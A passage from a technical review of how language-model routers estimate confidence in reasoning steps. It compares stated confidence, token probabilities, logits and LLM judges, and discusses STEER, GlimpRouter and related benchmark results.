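| TriviaQA (trivia) | ECE | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | AUROC | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | AUROC | 0.806 | 0.842 |
| SuperGPQA, other subjects | AUROC | 0.522 | 0.537 |

The ordinary model stated confidence of around 85% or 95% for more than 80% of its trivia answers, while the reasoning model used a wider range of confidence levels. For this pair, though, ranking improved much less than ECE, and on the hard non-mathematical questions in SuperGPQA neither model ranks its answers much better than chance. Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration to reasoning steps such as trying alternatives and backtracking. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on and worsened when they removed those steps from the text.

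A router would have trouble using this because it needs a number after every step and has no time for long deliberation on each one. Training for long reasoning also isn't enough by itself. One of the seven models in Cacioli's trivia test was an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. With a short prompt, its stated confidence failed the same check as the others.

How an experimenter measures token probability can also affect whether stated confidence beats it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested 20 combinations of five models and four sets of short questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label the same, and changed only the text before the answer when computing the probability of its tokens.

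| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

Stated confidence does better than the token probabilities in the second row and worse than those in the third. Counting only clear reversals, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations by AUROC and in 8 by ECE. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. A published comparison is therefore hard to interpret if it doesn't report where the probabilities were read, whichever signal it favours. Step confidence uses the probabilities that the small model computes as it writes, as in the third row, so the result more relevant to routing favours token probability. However, the evidence is for answers of a few words, and a reasoning step is much longer.

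Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 ways of estimating confidence without access to a model's probabilities, and none was best across all their models and datasets. Methods in which the model compares several candidate answers generally did well. With one such prompt, the model lists the most likely answers with a confidence for each, such as 0.70 for A and 0.20 for B, so it can't give 95% to all of them. This works better for questions with short answers than for reasoning steps, because differently worded steps can be equally good.

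### Why confident words come apart from accuracy

One explanation is that language models learn to imitate human writing, in which expressions of certainty do more than report a probability. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) review research showing that people hedge to be polite, sound certain to persuade, and round their numbers to multiples of five. A model that has learned these habits could write "95%" because it is a common thing to write after an answer.

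Later training may add to the effect. Ulmer and colleagues list alignment for helpfulness, training data and the context of the conversation as sources of overconfidence. If the people who rate responses prefer an assured tone, training on their ratings will encourage it. Wang and Zhang also warn that a stated confidence figure may reflect a learned style of communication. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Tian and colleagues found fairly good calibration in models trained on such ratings.

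Another explanation is that the model has useful information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Cacioli's test of Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions provides direct evidence for this. The model's stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.55. In the same forward pass, the entropy at the first token of the reply had an AUROC of 0.70, and a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.81.

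Cacioli also summarises three 2026 studies that looked for the cause inside the network. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model works out its confidence while generating an answer, then stores that confidence and retrieves it later. Miao and Ungar found that the signals for being correct and for stated confidence are perpendicular directions in the model's activations, so one can change without the other. *Wired for Overconfidence* identified circuits that raise stated confidence on wrong answers. Together, these findings suggest that training could improve the connection between what a model computes and what it writes.

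### Training a model to state its confidence

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models with a loss that rewards an accurate percentage. The model answers a question and then writes a whole number i from 0 to N, with N = 100 for percentages. Let q_i be the probability it gives to writing i, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is

ℓ = Σ q_i (y − i/N)²

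If answers to such questions are right with probability η, the average loss from writing i is

η(1 − i/N)² + (1 − η)(i/N)² = (i/N − η)² + η(1 − η)

The last term is the same for every i, so the model does best by putting all its probability on the number closest to η. If it is right two times in three, that number is 67, and writing 95 instead adds 0.08 to the average loss. The method requires only a label for whether each answer was right, not a "true" confidence to aim for.

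Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and tested them on that dataset and four others. The table gives the ECE before and after training.

| Model | Average of five datasets | GSM8K (school word problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.190 → 0.128 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.131 → 0.130 |
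| Ministral-8B | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.293 → 0.213 |

The average improvement is large for two of the models. The gains are smaller on GSM8K, which is the closest of the five datasets to the material that stepwise routers handle, and Qwen doesn't improve on it. AUROC also improved, by up to 14.4% over the best competing method.

Such training can easily go wrong, as it first did when Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence. The model answered each of 2,000 questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the target confidence for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The preregistered plan kept only questions where the model's most frequent answer was correct. This left nearly all the targets close to 95%, and training lowered the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.55 to 0.51. When Cacioli included the other questions, the AUROC rose to 0.77, above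 the 0.70 for entropy. A control with shuffled targets stayed at chance, so the improvement did not come only from learning the format.

The second result came from a change made after the planned test had failed, so it needs repeating. Almost all of the trained model's stated confidences were either 5% or 95%, each about half the time, so a router using them could escalate about half of the answers or none, with hardly anything in between. The model's accuracy on the trivia questions also dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%.

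Applying either method to single steps would require a label for each step, which the final answer doesn't provide. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked solutions to olympiad-level problems. On the hardest set, they found a faulty step in 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer. Training a small model to state confidence in its steps would therefore need much the same data as training a PRM.

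### From a model's own answer to another model's step

Judges share some of these weaknesses because they also give ratings in writing. Their scores can cluster together, change with the prompt or arrive in a form that the router can't read. A single written digit also leaves out any information in the probabilities of the other digits.

The amount of overconfidence in stated confidence does not carry over to judge scores. A judge is usually a stronger model reading text it didn't write, and Zhao and colleagues compared four judges and found no common tendency to score near the top of the scale. ECE also has no clear meaning for judge scores, since a usefulness score is not a probability.

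Kim and Kang tested a case between these two. They replaced the model's answer with a prewritten one and had the model generate only its confidence. The confidence scores barely differed between right answers and plausible wrong ones, and they varied with how a right answer was written. They were also biased toward wrong answers that the model itself had given. The first two weaknesses could affect any judge, while the third is a reason to have a different model check the answers.

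Results from translation are more encouraging. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) had two models rate single words in their own translations without telling them who had translated the text, so the task was close to a judge's. Written ratings found errors about as well as internal ratings based on token probabilities. Llama3-70B did best with six verbal labels, scoring 0.17 on a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms, compared with 0.13 for entropy and 0.06 for guessing. All these scores are low. The labels were also much better calibrated than numbers between 0 and 1, with an expected calibration error of 0.09 against 0.24. Written and internal ratings hardly correlated, so each seems to catch errors the other misses.

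### How often judges catch a wrong step

The usual test gives a judge a complete solution and asks it to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. ProcessBench has 3,400 such solutions. Its score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on flawless ones, so a judge that always answers "no error" gets zero. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 scored 32.6 with 7 billion parameters and 61.2 with 72 billion. The preview version of QwQ-32B, SpecReason's main judge, scored 71.5 overall, with 88.0 on school word problems and 61.3 on the hardest problems.

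*PRMBench* (2025) labels every step and separates the two mistakes a judge can make, rejecting a sound step and accepting a faulty one. GPT-4o was right about 82.9% of the sound steps and 58.2% of the faulty ones. For an early Gemini reasoning model, the figures were 89.0% and 49.8%. The best models scored 68.8 overall, and people scored 83.8.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same leniency in a more extreme form. They had mathematicians label 1,860 steps that three leading models wrote for recent olympiad problems, then tested 29 judges. The figures below are calculated from the two averages they published for each judge.

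| Judge | Sound steps it passed | Faulty steps it caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

The weaker judges passed almost everything. Newer models have since overtaken the top judges, but most published routing experiments use large models about the size of Qwen3-32B. If 20 of 100 drafts were faulty, a judge with Qwen3-32B's error rates would reject about 7 of them and 6 sound ones, and the other 13 faulty drafts would enter the solution. Rejecting 13 drafts at random would catch about 3 faulty ones.

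That is probably too pessimistic for routing, because these solutions contain subtle mistakes by strong models. Pandit and colleagues found that all three judges they examined closely caught errors more easily when they came from the weakest of the three models that wrote the solutions, and a router's small model is much weaker than that one.

A router's judge also has an easier task than identifying the first error in a finished solution, since it is given one new step at a time. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested both tasks on the same 450 solutions. People had approved every step of these solutions, and a language model then rewrote one middle step in each so that it no longer followed.

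| Judge | Caught the bad step when shown it in context | Rejected the original, sound step | Reported an error in a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 40.4% |

Judging step by step was clearly easier than finding the bad step in a whole solution, where the judges named the right one only 56 to 68% of the time. At o4-mini's rates, a router given 100 drafts, 20 of them faulty, would catch 18 of the faulty drafts and wrongly reject 8 correct ones. The errors in this test were planted, though, and a planted contradiction may be easier to notice than a natural mistake. GPT-4.1 caught 83% of the planted errors, compared with 14% of the errors in Hard2Verify, and a judge in a real router would probably perform somewhere between the two.

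### Fluent mistakes and unfamiliar methods

Many of the errors that judges miss are gaps in an argument that reads well. In a formal logic example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution concludes that a system is "controlled" from the facts that it is operational and has dispensers, but never cites the rule that links those facts to the conclusion. A formal checker rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it, apparently supplying the missing rule themselves. Pandit and colleagues saw similar cases in olympiad proofs, where one judge accepted a general claim that the solution had proved only for a single input.

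Mittal and Arike measured this leniency by removing up to 70% of the middle steps from each solution and having judges rate its completeness from 0 to 4. The average score stayed near 3 even with 70% removed. The reference scores are also model-generated, since they came from GPT-4.1 with the full solution in view, but an average near 3 is hard to justify when most of the middle steps are missing. The judges seem to have treated smooth text as a sign of complete reasoning.

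Judges can also be too harsh on valid but unusual steps. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested three models with 14 to 20 billion parameters on equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The standard solution subtracts 2x from both sides. An unusual but valid one first doubles both sides, giving 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, and reaches the same answer. The judges accepted 92 to 98% of the standard solutions but rejected 76 to 85% of the valid unusual ones. Across all the unusual solutions, including those with real mistakes, they located the first error, or correctly reported none, only 14 to 24% of the time.

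A third of the unusual solutions involved squaring both sides or multiplying by an expression containing x. These moves can introduce false answers, so a strict judge might reject the solutions even though they included a check for such answers. But even if the most lenient judge rejected that entire third, it must also have rejected at least 63% of the other solutions, which used only plainly valid moves such as doubling both sides.

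In a router, rejecting a valid but unusual draft only wastes time, while accepting a fluent mistake can spoil the solution. Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. After Mazdarani and Toxtli trained Qwen3-14B on examples with written explanations, it accepted 86% of the valid unusual solutions, up from 16%. But it flagged as faulty only 11% of the unusual solutions in which a bad step still led to the right answer, down from 74%.

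### Prompts, scales and time to think

A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on how the question is posed. Pandit and colleagues compared two prompts for finding the first error. Judges either gave its position directly or gave a verdict on every step, with the first "no" taken as the error. On a scale where random guessing scores 50, switching to step-by-step verdicts raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8 and lowered Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. Stronger models tended to gain from the switch, but not reliably, and Pandit and colleagues advise testing both prompts on each judge. In *PRMBench*, adding worked examples to the prompt changed three models' scores by only about a point.

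SpecReason's ten-point scale is coarse, but a finer scale doesn't guarantee more precise judgements. The small models in the trivia test could give any of 101 values but mostly gave 95 or higher.

Letting a judge reason for longer helps more consistently. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its score for labelling steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B did not meaningfully improve its score. The reasoning models in Hard2Verify ran at their highest effort and could write up to 32,000 tokens per solution, whereas SpecReason's judge writes one digit with no reasoning before it. A one-digit judge would therefore probably do worse than these results suggest. Letting it reason would use up the computation saved, since a judge that writes 300 tokens about a 100-token draft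 generates three times as many tokens as the draft contains.

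## How token probabilities become a confidence score for a step

A small model computes logits for every token it writes, so a router can use them to estimate its confidence without prompting the small or large model for more text. The router has to turn the logits at each token into one number, combine those numbers over the step, and set a threshold below which the large model takes over. Routing systems differ in how they do each of these, and their choices affect which steps they escalate.

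### Measures at a single token

Most routers use one of the four measures below. In the formulas, p₁ and p₂ are the highest and second-highest probabilities. The last two columns show the value of each measure for two invented examples, in which the token has only three possible values.

| Measure | Formula | Logits 10, 9, 0 | Logits 6, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | max z | 10 | 6 |
| Top probability | p₁ | 0.73 | 0.99 |
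| Entropy | −Σ p ln p | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Top-two margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0.46 | 0.98 |

Confidence is higher at the first token when measured by the largest logit, but higher at the second by the other three measures. The first token has a close alternative with a logit of 9, which lowers the top probability but does not affect the largest logit.

Measures based on probabilities can disagree too. Suppose the model splits its probability equally between two options at one token, and at another gives 0.5 to one option and 0.01 to each of fifty others. The top probability is 0.5 both times. The margin rises from 0 to 0.49, which suggests more confidence at the second token, but entropy rises from 0.69 to 2.65, which suggests much less.

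*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) uses the margin to route whole multiple-choice questions. It computes probabilities over the valid answer labels only, so other ways of starting a reply don't affect the score. A reasoning step has no such list of valid options, and two equally good words can produce a small margin.

Some routers use the probability of the token the model wrote. This may not be the most likely token, because models usually choose tokens partly at random. With logits of 10, 9 and 0, a model that samples from the resulting probabilities writes the second token about 27% of the time. When it does, the written token's probability is 0.27, while the top probability is still 0.73. Perplexity, a common summary of the written tokens' probabilities, is the exponential of minus their average logarithm.

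### What the largest logit adds

The largest logit and the top probability are linked by an identity:

max z = ln p₁ + ln Σ exp(z_u)

In the two examples above, this gives 10 = −0.31 + 10.31 and 6 = −0.01 + 6.01. The last term measures the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removes. The largest logit can therefore be a better signal than the top probability only if the overall level is informative.

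Raw logits are not comparable across models. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) points out that models can differ widely in their logits even when their probabilities agree. A largest logit of 25 could be high for one model and low for another, so a threshold set on one model's raw logits can't be reused for a different model.

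Within one model, the overall level of the logits may be informative. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, argue that it reflects how much relevant text was in the model's training data. When they prompted Llama 2 to name a president, the most likely first token had a probability of only 0.377, because many names would have been correct. A model trained on no text about presidents might also spread its probability over many names. They propose that the model with relevant training data would have several high logits and the one without it several low ones, a difference that the probabilities don't show.

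The theoretical case for this is weak. It rests on rewriting the usual training loss to include a term that penalises large logits, but the rewritten loss is the same function as before, so adding a constant to every logit still doesn't change it. Training therefore doesn't directly push the overall level of the logits up or down. That level might still track familiarity as a side effect of how the network computes its logits, but only experiments can show whether it does.

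Their experiments support using logits. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their measure had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 across six Llama models, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for entropy. This is evidence that logits contain information that probabilities lack. But the measure combines several of the highest logits at each token and then averages over the least reliable tokens in the answer, so the result is only indirect evidence for using the largest logit to score reasoning steps.

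### Which tokens to count

STEER's step confidence is an average of largest logits. If step i has L tokens and z_ij is the list of logits at its j-th token, then

Φ_i = (1/L) Σ_j max(z_ij)

For mathematical problems, Lee and colleagues average only over tokens in mathematical expressions, because those matter most to whether a solution is right. For other tasks, they use every token. In the faulty step from the problem about Ben's age, "Expand: 3x − 4 = 2x + 5", the average would include the wrong 4 but not the word "Expand".

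An average can still hide a single doubtful token. Suppose the small model's top probability was 0.55 at that 4 and 0.98 or 0.99 at the other eight mathematical tokens. The average would be about 0.94, slightly higher than the average for a step with 0.93 at every token. Using the minimum instead would give the faulty step a score of 0.55 and the other step 0.93.

*From Tokens to Steps* (2026) uses the minimum for this reason, scoring a step by the lowest log-probability among its tokens. But longer steps are more likely to contain a low value. If 2% of the tokens in sound steps have low probabilities, and they occur independently, a 10-token step has an 18% chance of including one and a 50-token step has a 64% chance. A router that uses the minimum will therefore tend to escalate long steps even when they are routine.

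*Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) presents evidence for averaging token log-probabilities. It compared each step's mean log-probability with a score from a process reward model (PRM), using 8,000 solutions to MATH-500 problems by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two rankings agreed with an nDCG of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. However, even a random ranking can have a high nDCG when most items are good. If a solution has five steps and the PRM scores four of them 1 and the other 0, ranking the steps at random gives an average nDCG of 0.92.

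Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used the same PRM in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens* and found much weaker agreement. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rank correlation between the PRM's score and entropy-based step confidence was 0.52 on GSM8K and 0.25 on MATH-500. They also used the PRM to label steps as correct or incorrect, and measured how well three kinds of step confidence separated the correct steps from the incorrect ones. The table gives the AUROC for each on MATH-500.

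| Model | Top probability | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.581 | 0.578 | 0.575 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.640 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.554 |

These measures all perform about the same here, only a little better than chance. Mistakes in the PRM's labels may have lowered the figures somewhat. Ma, Yuan and colleagues did not test raw logits, so the largest logit could do better.

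The best choice of tokens also depends on the task. *Rethinking Stepwise Model Routing* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about tables, where some steps look up cells or calculate with them. The average entropy of correct and incorrect steps differed by 0.14 in ordinary text steps, but by only 0.06 in steps that worked with the table. Tokens copied from the table had a different spread of entropies from the words around them, and averaging them together blurred the signal. The paper's router, EcoTab, therefore checks which tokens match the table's headers or cells and averages the two kinds separately.

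### How STEER decides what counts as low

Logits have no natural scale, so a step confidence of 28 means little on its own. STEER compares it with the scores from other problems at the same step number. The system works through a set of problems together, and once every unfinished solution has its fourth step, for example, it collects the scores for those steps.

Lee and colleagues observed that such scores tend to form two humps, which they treat as a confident group and an unconfident group. They model the scores as a mixture of two bell curves:

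P(Φ) = π_c N(Φ; μ_c, σ_c²) + π_u N(Φ; μ_u, σ_u²)

Here π is a group's share of the scores, μ is its mean and σ is its standard deviation. The system estimates all six values with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which doesn't need labels for which steps are correct. Starting from a guess, the algorithm calculates each score's chance of belonging to each group, uses those chances to re-estimate the shares, means and standard deviations, and repeats until the values barely change. The system treats the group with the higher mean as the confident one.

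The chance that a given score belongs to the confident group is that group's part of the total:

P(confident | Φ) = π_c N(Φ; μ_c, σ_c²) / P(Φ)

Suppose the confident group has 70% of the scores, a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the unconfident group has 30% of the scores, a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 2. A score of 28 is halfway between the means. The confident curve has a height of 0.109 there and the unconfident curve 0.121. Multiplying each height by its group's share gives 0.0765 and 0.0363, so the chance that the score belongs to the confident group is 0.0765 / (0.0765 + 0.0363), or about 0.68. The chance is above one half because the confident group is more than twice as large, even though the unconfident curve is slightly higher at 28.

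| Score | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of belonging to the confident group | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The operator sets a threshold for this chance. After a score of 28, the small model would write the next step if the threshold were 0.6, but the large model would write it if the threshold were 0.8. A low score leads to a rewrite only at the first step.

The arbitrary level of the logits doesn't affect the result of this procedure. If a different model's logits were all 10 higher, its scores and both means would also be 10 higher, and the chance would still be 0.68. Fitting the curves separately at each step also lets the cutoff change from step to step. That could be useful, because *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that the calibration error of confidence based on log-probabilities rose from 0.19 at the first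 step to 0.31 at the eighth.

However, the result is not the probability that the step is correct. The algorithm divides any set of scores into two groups, even if all the problems are easy or all of them are too hard for the small model. A step in a set of hard problems could be placed in the confident group with a score that would be low in an easier set. STEER's decision about one problem therefore depends on which other problems it is solving at the same time.

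Unequal standard deviations cause a smaller problem. If the unconfident group's curve is wider, it falls more slowly on both sides, so a score far above both means can look more like it belongs to that group. In the example, the probability of belonging to the confident group peaks at a score of about 35 and then declines. Scores that high would be rare because they are more than three standard deviations above the confident mean, but a poor fit could move the peak closer to that mean.

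After the large model writes a step, STEER computes the confidence score from that model's logits and, if the score is high, gives the next step to the small model. This works only if the small model can continue from any point where the large model was confident, which may not be true in a difficult passage. It also means that the scores at a given step come from two models. If STEER fits both sets together, the two humps may partly reflect the models' different logit levels.

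### Tests of STEER's design

To compare measures of token confidence, Lee and colleagues escalated a fixed percentage of solutions at each step instead of using the bell curves. With 200 unfinished solutions and a setting of 30%, for example, the large model would write the next step for the 60 with the lowest confidence. The large model is then used about equally often with every measure, so a difference in accuracy should reflect which solutions were escalated.

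They ran this test on MATH-500 with a Gemma 3 pair and a Qwen2.5-Math pair, comparing the largest logit, the top probability and entropy. Accuracy was similar for all three when they escalated only a small percentage, but the largest logit gave the highest accuracy at higher percentages. They conclude that all three measures can identify the clearest cases of low confidence, and that the largest logit ranks borderline ones better.

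That pattern fits the argument that correct answers compete for probability. A step with several good continuations could have low top probabilities but high logits, and a router based on probabilities would escalate it needlessly. But the comparison covers one benchmark, and the results appear as curves without any measure of uncertainty. It supports the largest logit as a reasonable default for models like these, though a different score may work better on other tasks.

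Another test divided the problems into smaller groups and ran STEER on each one separately, so that every fit used fewer scores.

| Problems per group | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 85.8% |
| 250 | 83.5% |
| 100 | 83.5% |
| 50 | 83.9% |

Accuracy fell by about two points when the set was first divided and did not fall further with smaller groups. Each of these figures comes from 500 problems and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the drop could be due to chance. On ACPBench, a set of planning questions, accuracy went from 64.5% with one group to 63.6% with ten. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that STEER works with limited samples.

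Even so, 50 problems is a lot for someone who sends one question at a time. The algorithm can't fit its curves to a single question, so the system would need scores saved from earlier questions, which this test did not cover. The groups also shrink as STEER runs because finished solutions drop out. By the later steps, the system is fitting its curves to the longest solutions, which are probably the harder ones.

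EcoTab avoids this dependence by learning in advance how its scores relate to the risk of failure. Ye and colleagues took a set of held-out solutions and located the step in each after which the large model needed to take over. They then fitted two curves, one for the entropy of table tokens and one for the entropy of text tokens, that each give a risk that the small model will fail on the next step. EcoTab combines the two risks a and b as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so risks of 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.58. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and 60% of the computation that the large model would need alone, EcoTab averaged 73.1% on five table benchmarks, compared with 71.8% for STEER. The improvement is small, and EcoTab requires solved example problems, which STEER does not.

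Lee and colleagues also checked whether STEER uses the large model more on harder problems. They used Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems with human difficulty ratings. Among correct solutions, the share of steps written by the large model increased with difficulty. The share was higher still in incorrect solutions. The signal therefore seems to detect trouble, but in the incorrect solutions, calling the large model more often wasn't enough to fix it.

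### GlimpRouter's single token

STEER can score a step only after a model has written it, whereas GlimpRouter chooses which model will write the step beforehand. If the small model's entropy at the step's first token is above a fixed threshold, the large model writes the step. The large model always writes the final answer.

Zeng and colleagues chose the first token because reasoning models often change direction at the start of a step, with a word such as "Wait", "But" or "So". They argue that averaging over the step dilutes this signal, since most of a step's tokens follow almost automatically from a few important ones. A 40-token step with an entropy of 1.9 at the first token and 0.05 at each of the others has an average entropy of less than 0.1.

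A comparison of the measures used solutions to AIME and programming problems, with more than 10 million tokens of reasoning. The average entropies of whole steps formed one narrow peak. First-token entropies formed two peaks with a long tail of high values, which makes it easier to set a threshold. A worked example from AIME shows how a hard step can get a high value, but the wide spread alone doesn't show that the high values belong to the hard steps.

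In the problem, Alice chooses a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite non-empty set whose largest element is in A. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of the elements of A.

| Step | First-token entropy | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.2369 | Small model |
| Finds that the number of sets is a sum of powers of 2 | 0.3485 | Small model |
| Chooses a method | 1.8985 | Large model |
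| Divides 2,024 by 2 | 0.0046 | Small model |
| Divides 1,012 by 2 | 0.0008 | Small model |

At the third step, the small model's draft would have begun "Maybe I can try to find". The large model instead proposed dividing 2,024 by 2 repeatedly to get its binary form. The small model carried out the divisions and reached the right answer, 55.

Zeng and colleagues tested the choice of token by replacing first-token entropy with two measures taken over the whole step. They paired Qwen3-4B with DeepSeek's R1-32B and kept the share of escalated steps similar.

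| Test | First-token entropy | Average entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 60.8% | 58.3% | 59.2% |
| AIME25 | 51.7% | 46.7% | 47.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 54.6% | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 48.3% | 47.3% | 47.4% |

The first token did better every time, but most of the gaps are only one or two points. The largest gap, on AIME25, is 6 correct answers out of 120 (30 problems, each run four times). The comparison also leaves out the largest logit, so it doesn't show whether GlimpRouter's signal is better than STEER's.

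The threshold controls how often the large model takes over. The table shows the results on AIME25 for the same pair of models.

| Entropy threshold | Steps written by the large model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 45.0% |
| 1.8 | 2% | 45.8% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 51.7% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 55.0% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 55.7% |
| 0.01 | 83% | 55.8% |
| Large model alone | 100% | 46.7% |

Most of the gain comes from the first half of the steps that GlimpRouter hands over. But accuracy falls by 9 points between the last two rows, when the large model takes on the remaining 17% of steps. Zeng and colleagues attribute the mixed system's advantage to the large model's ability to correct earlier mistakes when it takes over. That can't be the whole explanation, because the large model can also correct itself when it works alone. The mixed solutions probably also benefit from being shorter, because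 Zeng and colleagues limited reasoning to 8,192 tokens, the same limit that seems to have favoured SpecReason over its large model.

First-token entropy can be high for reasons unrelated to difficulty. If the small model is equally likely to begin a step with "So", "Then" or "Now", the entropy is 1.10, which is above the threshold of 0.9 in Zeng and colleagues' main results. GlimpRouter would then call the large model just because of a choice of wording. This can't be what usually happens, since Zeng and colleagues found that the two models' steps differed more in meaning as the entropy rose, but it would account for some unnecessary calls.

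A mistake that appears later in a step has no effect on the first token's entropy. In another example from the paper, the small model wrote that a path with four changes of direction has four segments, when it has five. GlimpRouter did not send that step to the large model. The entropy was high at the start of the next step, so the large model took over, went back over the previous step and corrected the count.

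The signal also seems less suited to tables. Ye and colleagues had people examine 1,000 problems that the large model solved alone but GlimpRouter got wrong. They traced 82.7% of the failures to steps that looked up table entries or calculated with them. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that one fixed threshold may not suit every subject and that their method needs a model that separates its steps with blank lines.

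### When an API hides the logits

STEER needs the raw logits, which are available when the operator runs the model. A commercial API may return only a few log-probabilities, which are enough to calculate the top probability and the margin exactly. The largest logit can't be recovered from them, because each log-probability is a logit minus a normalizing term computed from all the logits.

Entropy can only be estimated, because it depends on the probabilities of tokens that the API doesn't return. If the five most likely tokens have a total probability of 0.95, the remaining 0.05 adds 0.15 to the entropy if it belongs to a single token, and 0.61 if it is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens.

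Si and colleagues needed a substitute for STEER's score when they used GPT-4.1-mini, because the API gave them only the top five log-probabilities at each token. They took the lowest top probability among the step's mathematical tokens:

S = min p₁, over the mathematical tokens in the step

With the invented probabilities above, the step with the misplaced 4 scores 0.55. Their router passes this score to a small trained network, along with simple facts such as the step's number and length. The minimum tends to be lower in long steps, and knowing the length could help the network allow for this.

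Si and colleagues suspect that this score is less informative than the average logit, because their router did less well against a PRM-based rival when it had to rely on the API. They may be right, but the score uses probabilities instead of logits and the minimum instead of the average. The API experiments also used a different large model, whose formatting didn't match the small model's. The results don't show which of these changes was responsible for the weaker performance.

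Another option is to average the log-probabilities and rescale the result. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents*, do this for single actions such as mouse clicks:

confidence = (mean log-probability + 3) / 3

The confidence score is 1 if the model was certain of every token and 0 if the mean log-probability is −3, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.05. The system keeps the small model's action if the score is at least 0.80 for an easy action or 0.92 for a hard one. These thresholds are looser than they look, since they correspond to typical token probabilities of only 0.55 and 0.79.

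## When token probabilities mislead

A token probability estimates how likely a word is to come next, but a router needs an estimate of whether the finished step is correct. A small model can assign high probability to every word of a false statement. It can also assign lower probability to words in a true statement when its probability is split among several good phrasings.

Suppose the price of a £50 shirt rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The shirt now costs £48, because the fall takes 20% off £60. The table shows two steps a small model might write, with invented top probabilities.

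| Step | Top probability at each word | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "The changes cancel out, so it still costs £50" (false) | 0.94 to 0.98 throughout | 0.96 |
| "A fifth of £60 is £12, which leaves £48" (true) | 0.28 at "A", 0.35 at "which", 0.60 at "leaves", 0.90 to 0.99 elsewhere | 0.78 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the router keeps the false step and escalates the true one. The false step has high probabilities because people often make the same mistake, so similar sentences are common in training text. The true step has low probabilities where other words would have worked as well, such as "20% of" at the start or "so it costs" near the end. Averaging only over the mathematical tokens, as Lee and colleagues do in STEER, would raise the true step to about 0.98. The router would still keep the false step, because its only number has a probability of about 0.96.

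Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction formally in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. Let s be the question and the text so far, A the next token and Y the final answer. Token entropy, H(A | s), measures uncertainty about the next token, whereas the aim of reasoning is to reduce H(Y | s), the uncertainty about the answer. While the model writes the true step, H(A | s) is high at some words even if H(Y | s) is close to zero. But a router that could measure H(Y | s) would still miss some errors, because both entropies are low when a model is certain of £50.

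### Tests on whole solutions

Token probabilities carry some information about correctness, most clearly over a whole solution. *REWIND* (Ding, Wang et al., 2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each MATH-500 question 20 times and compared the token entropies of the 9,951 non-empty responses.

| Measure over the whole response | Mean, right | Mean, wrong | AUROC |
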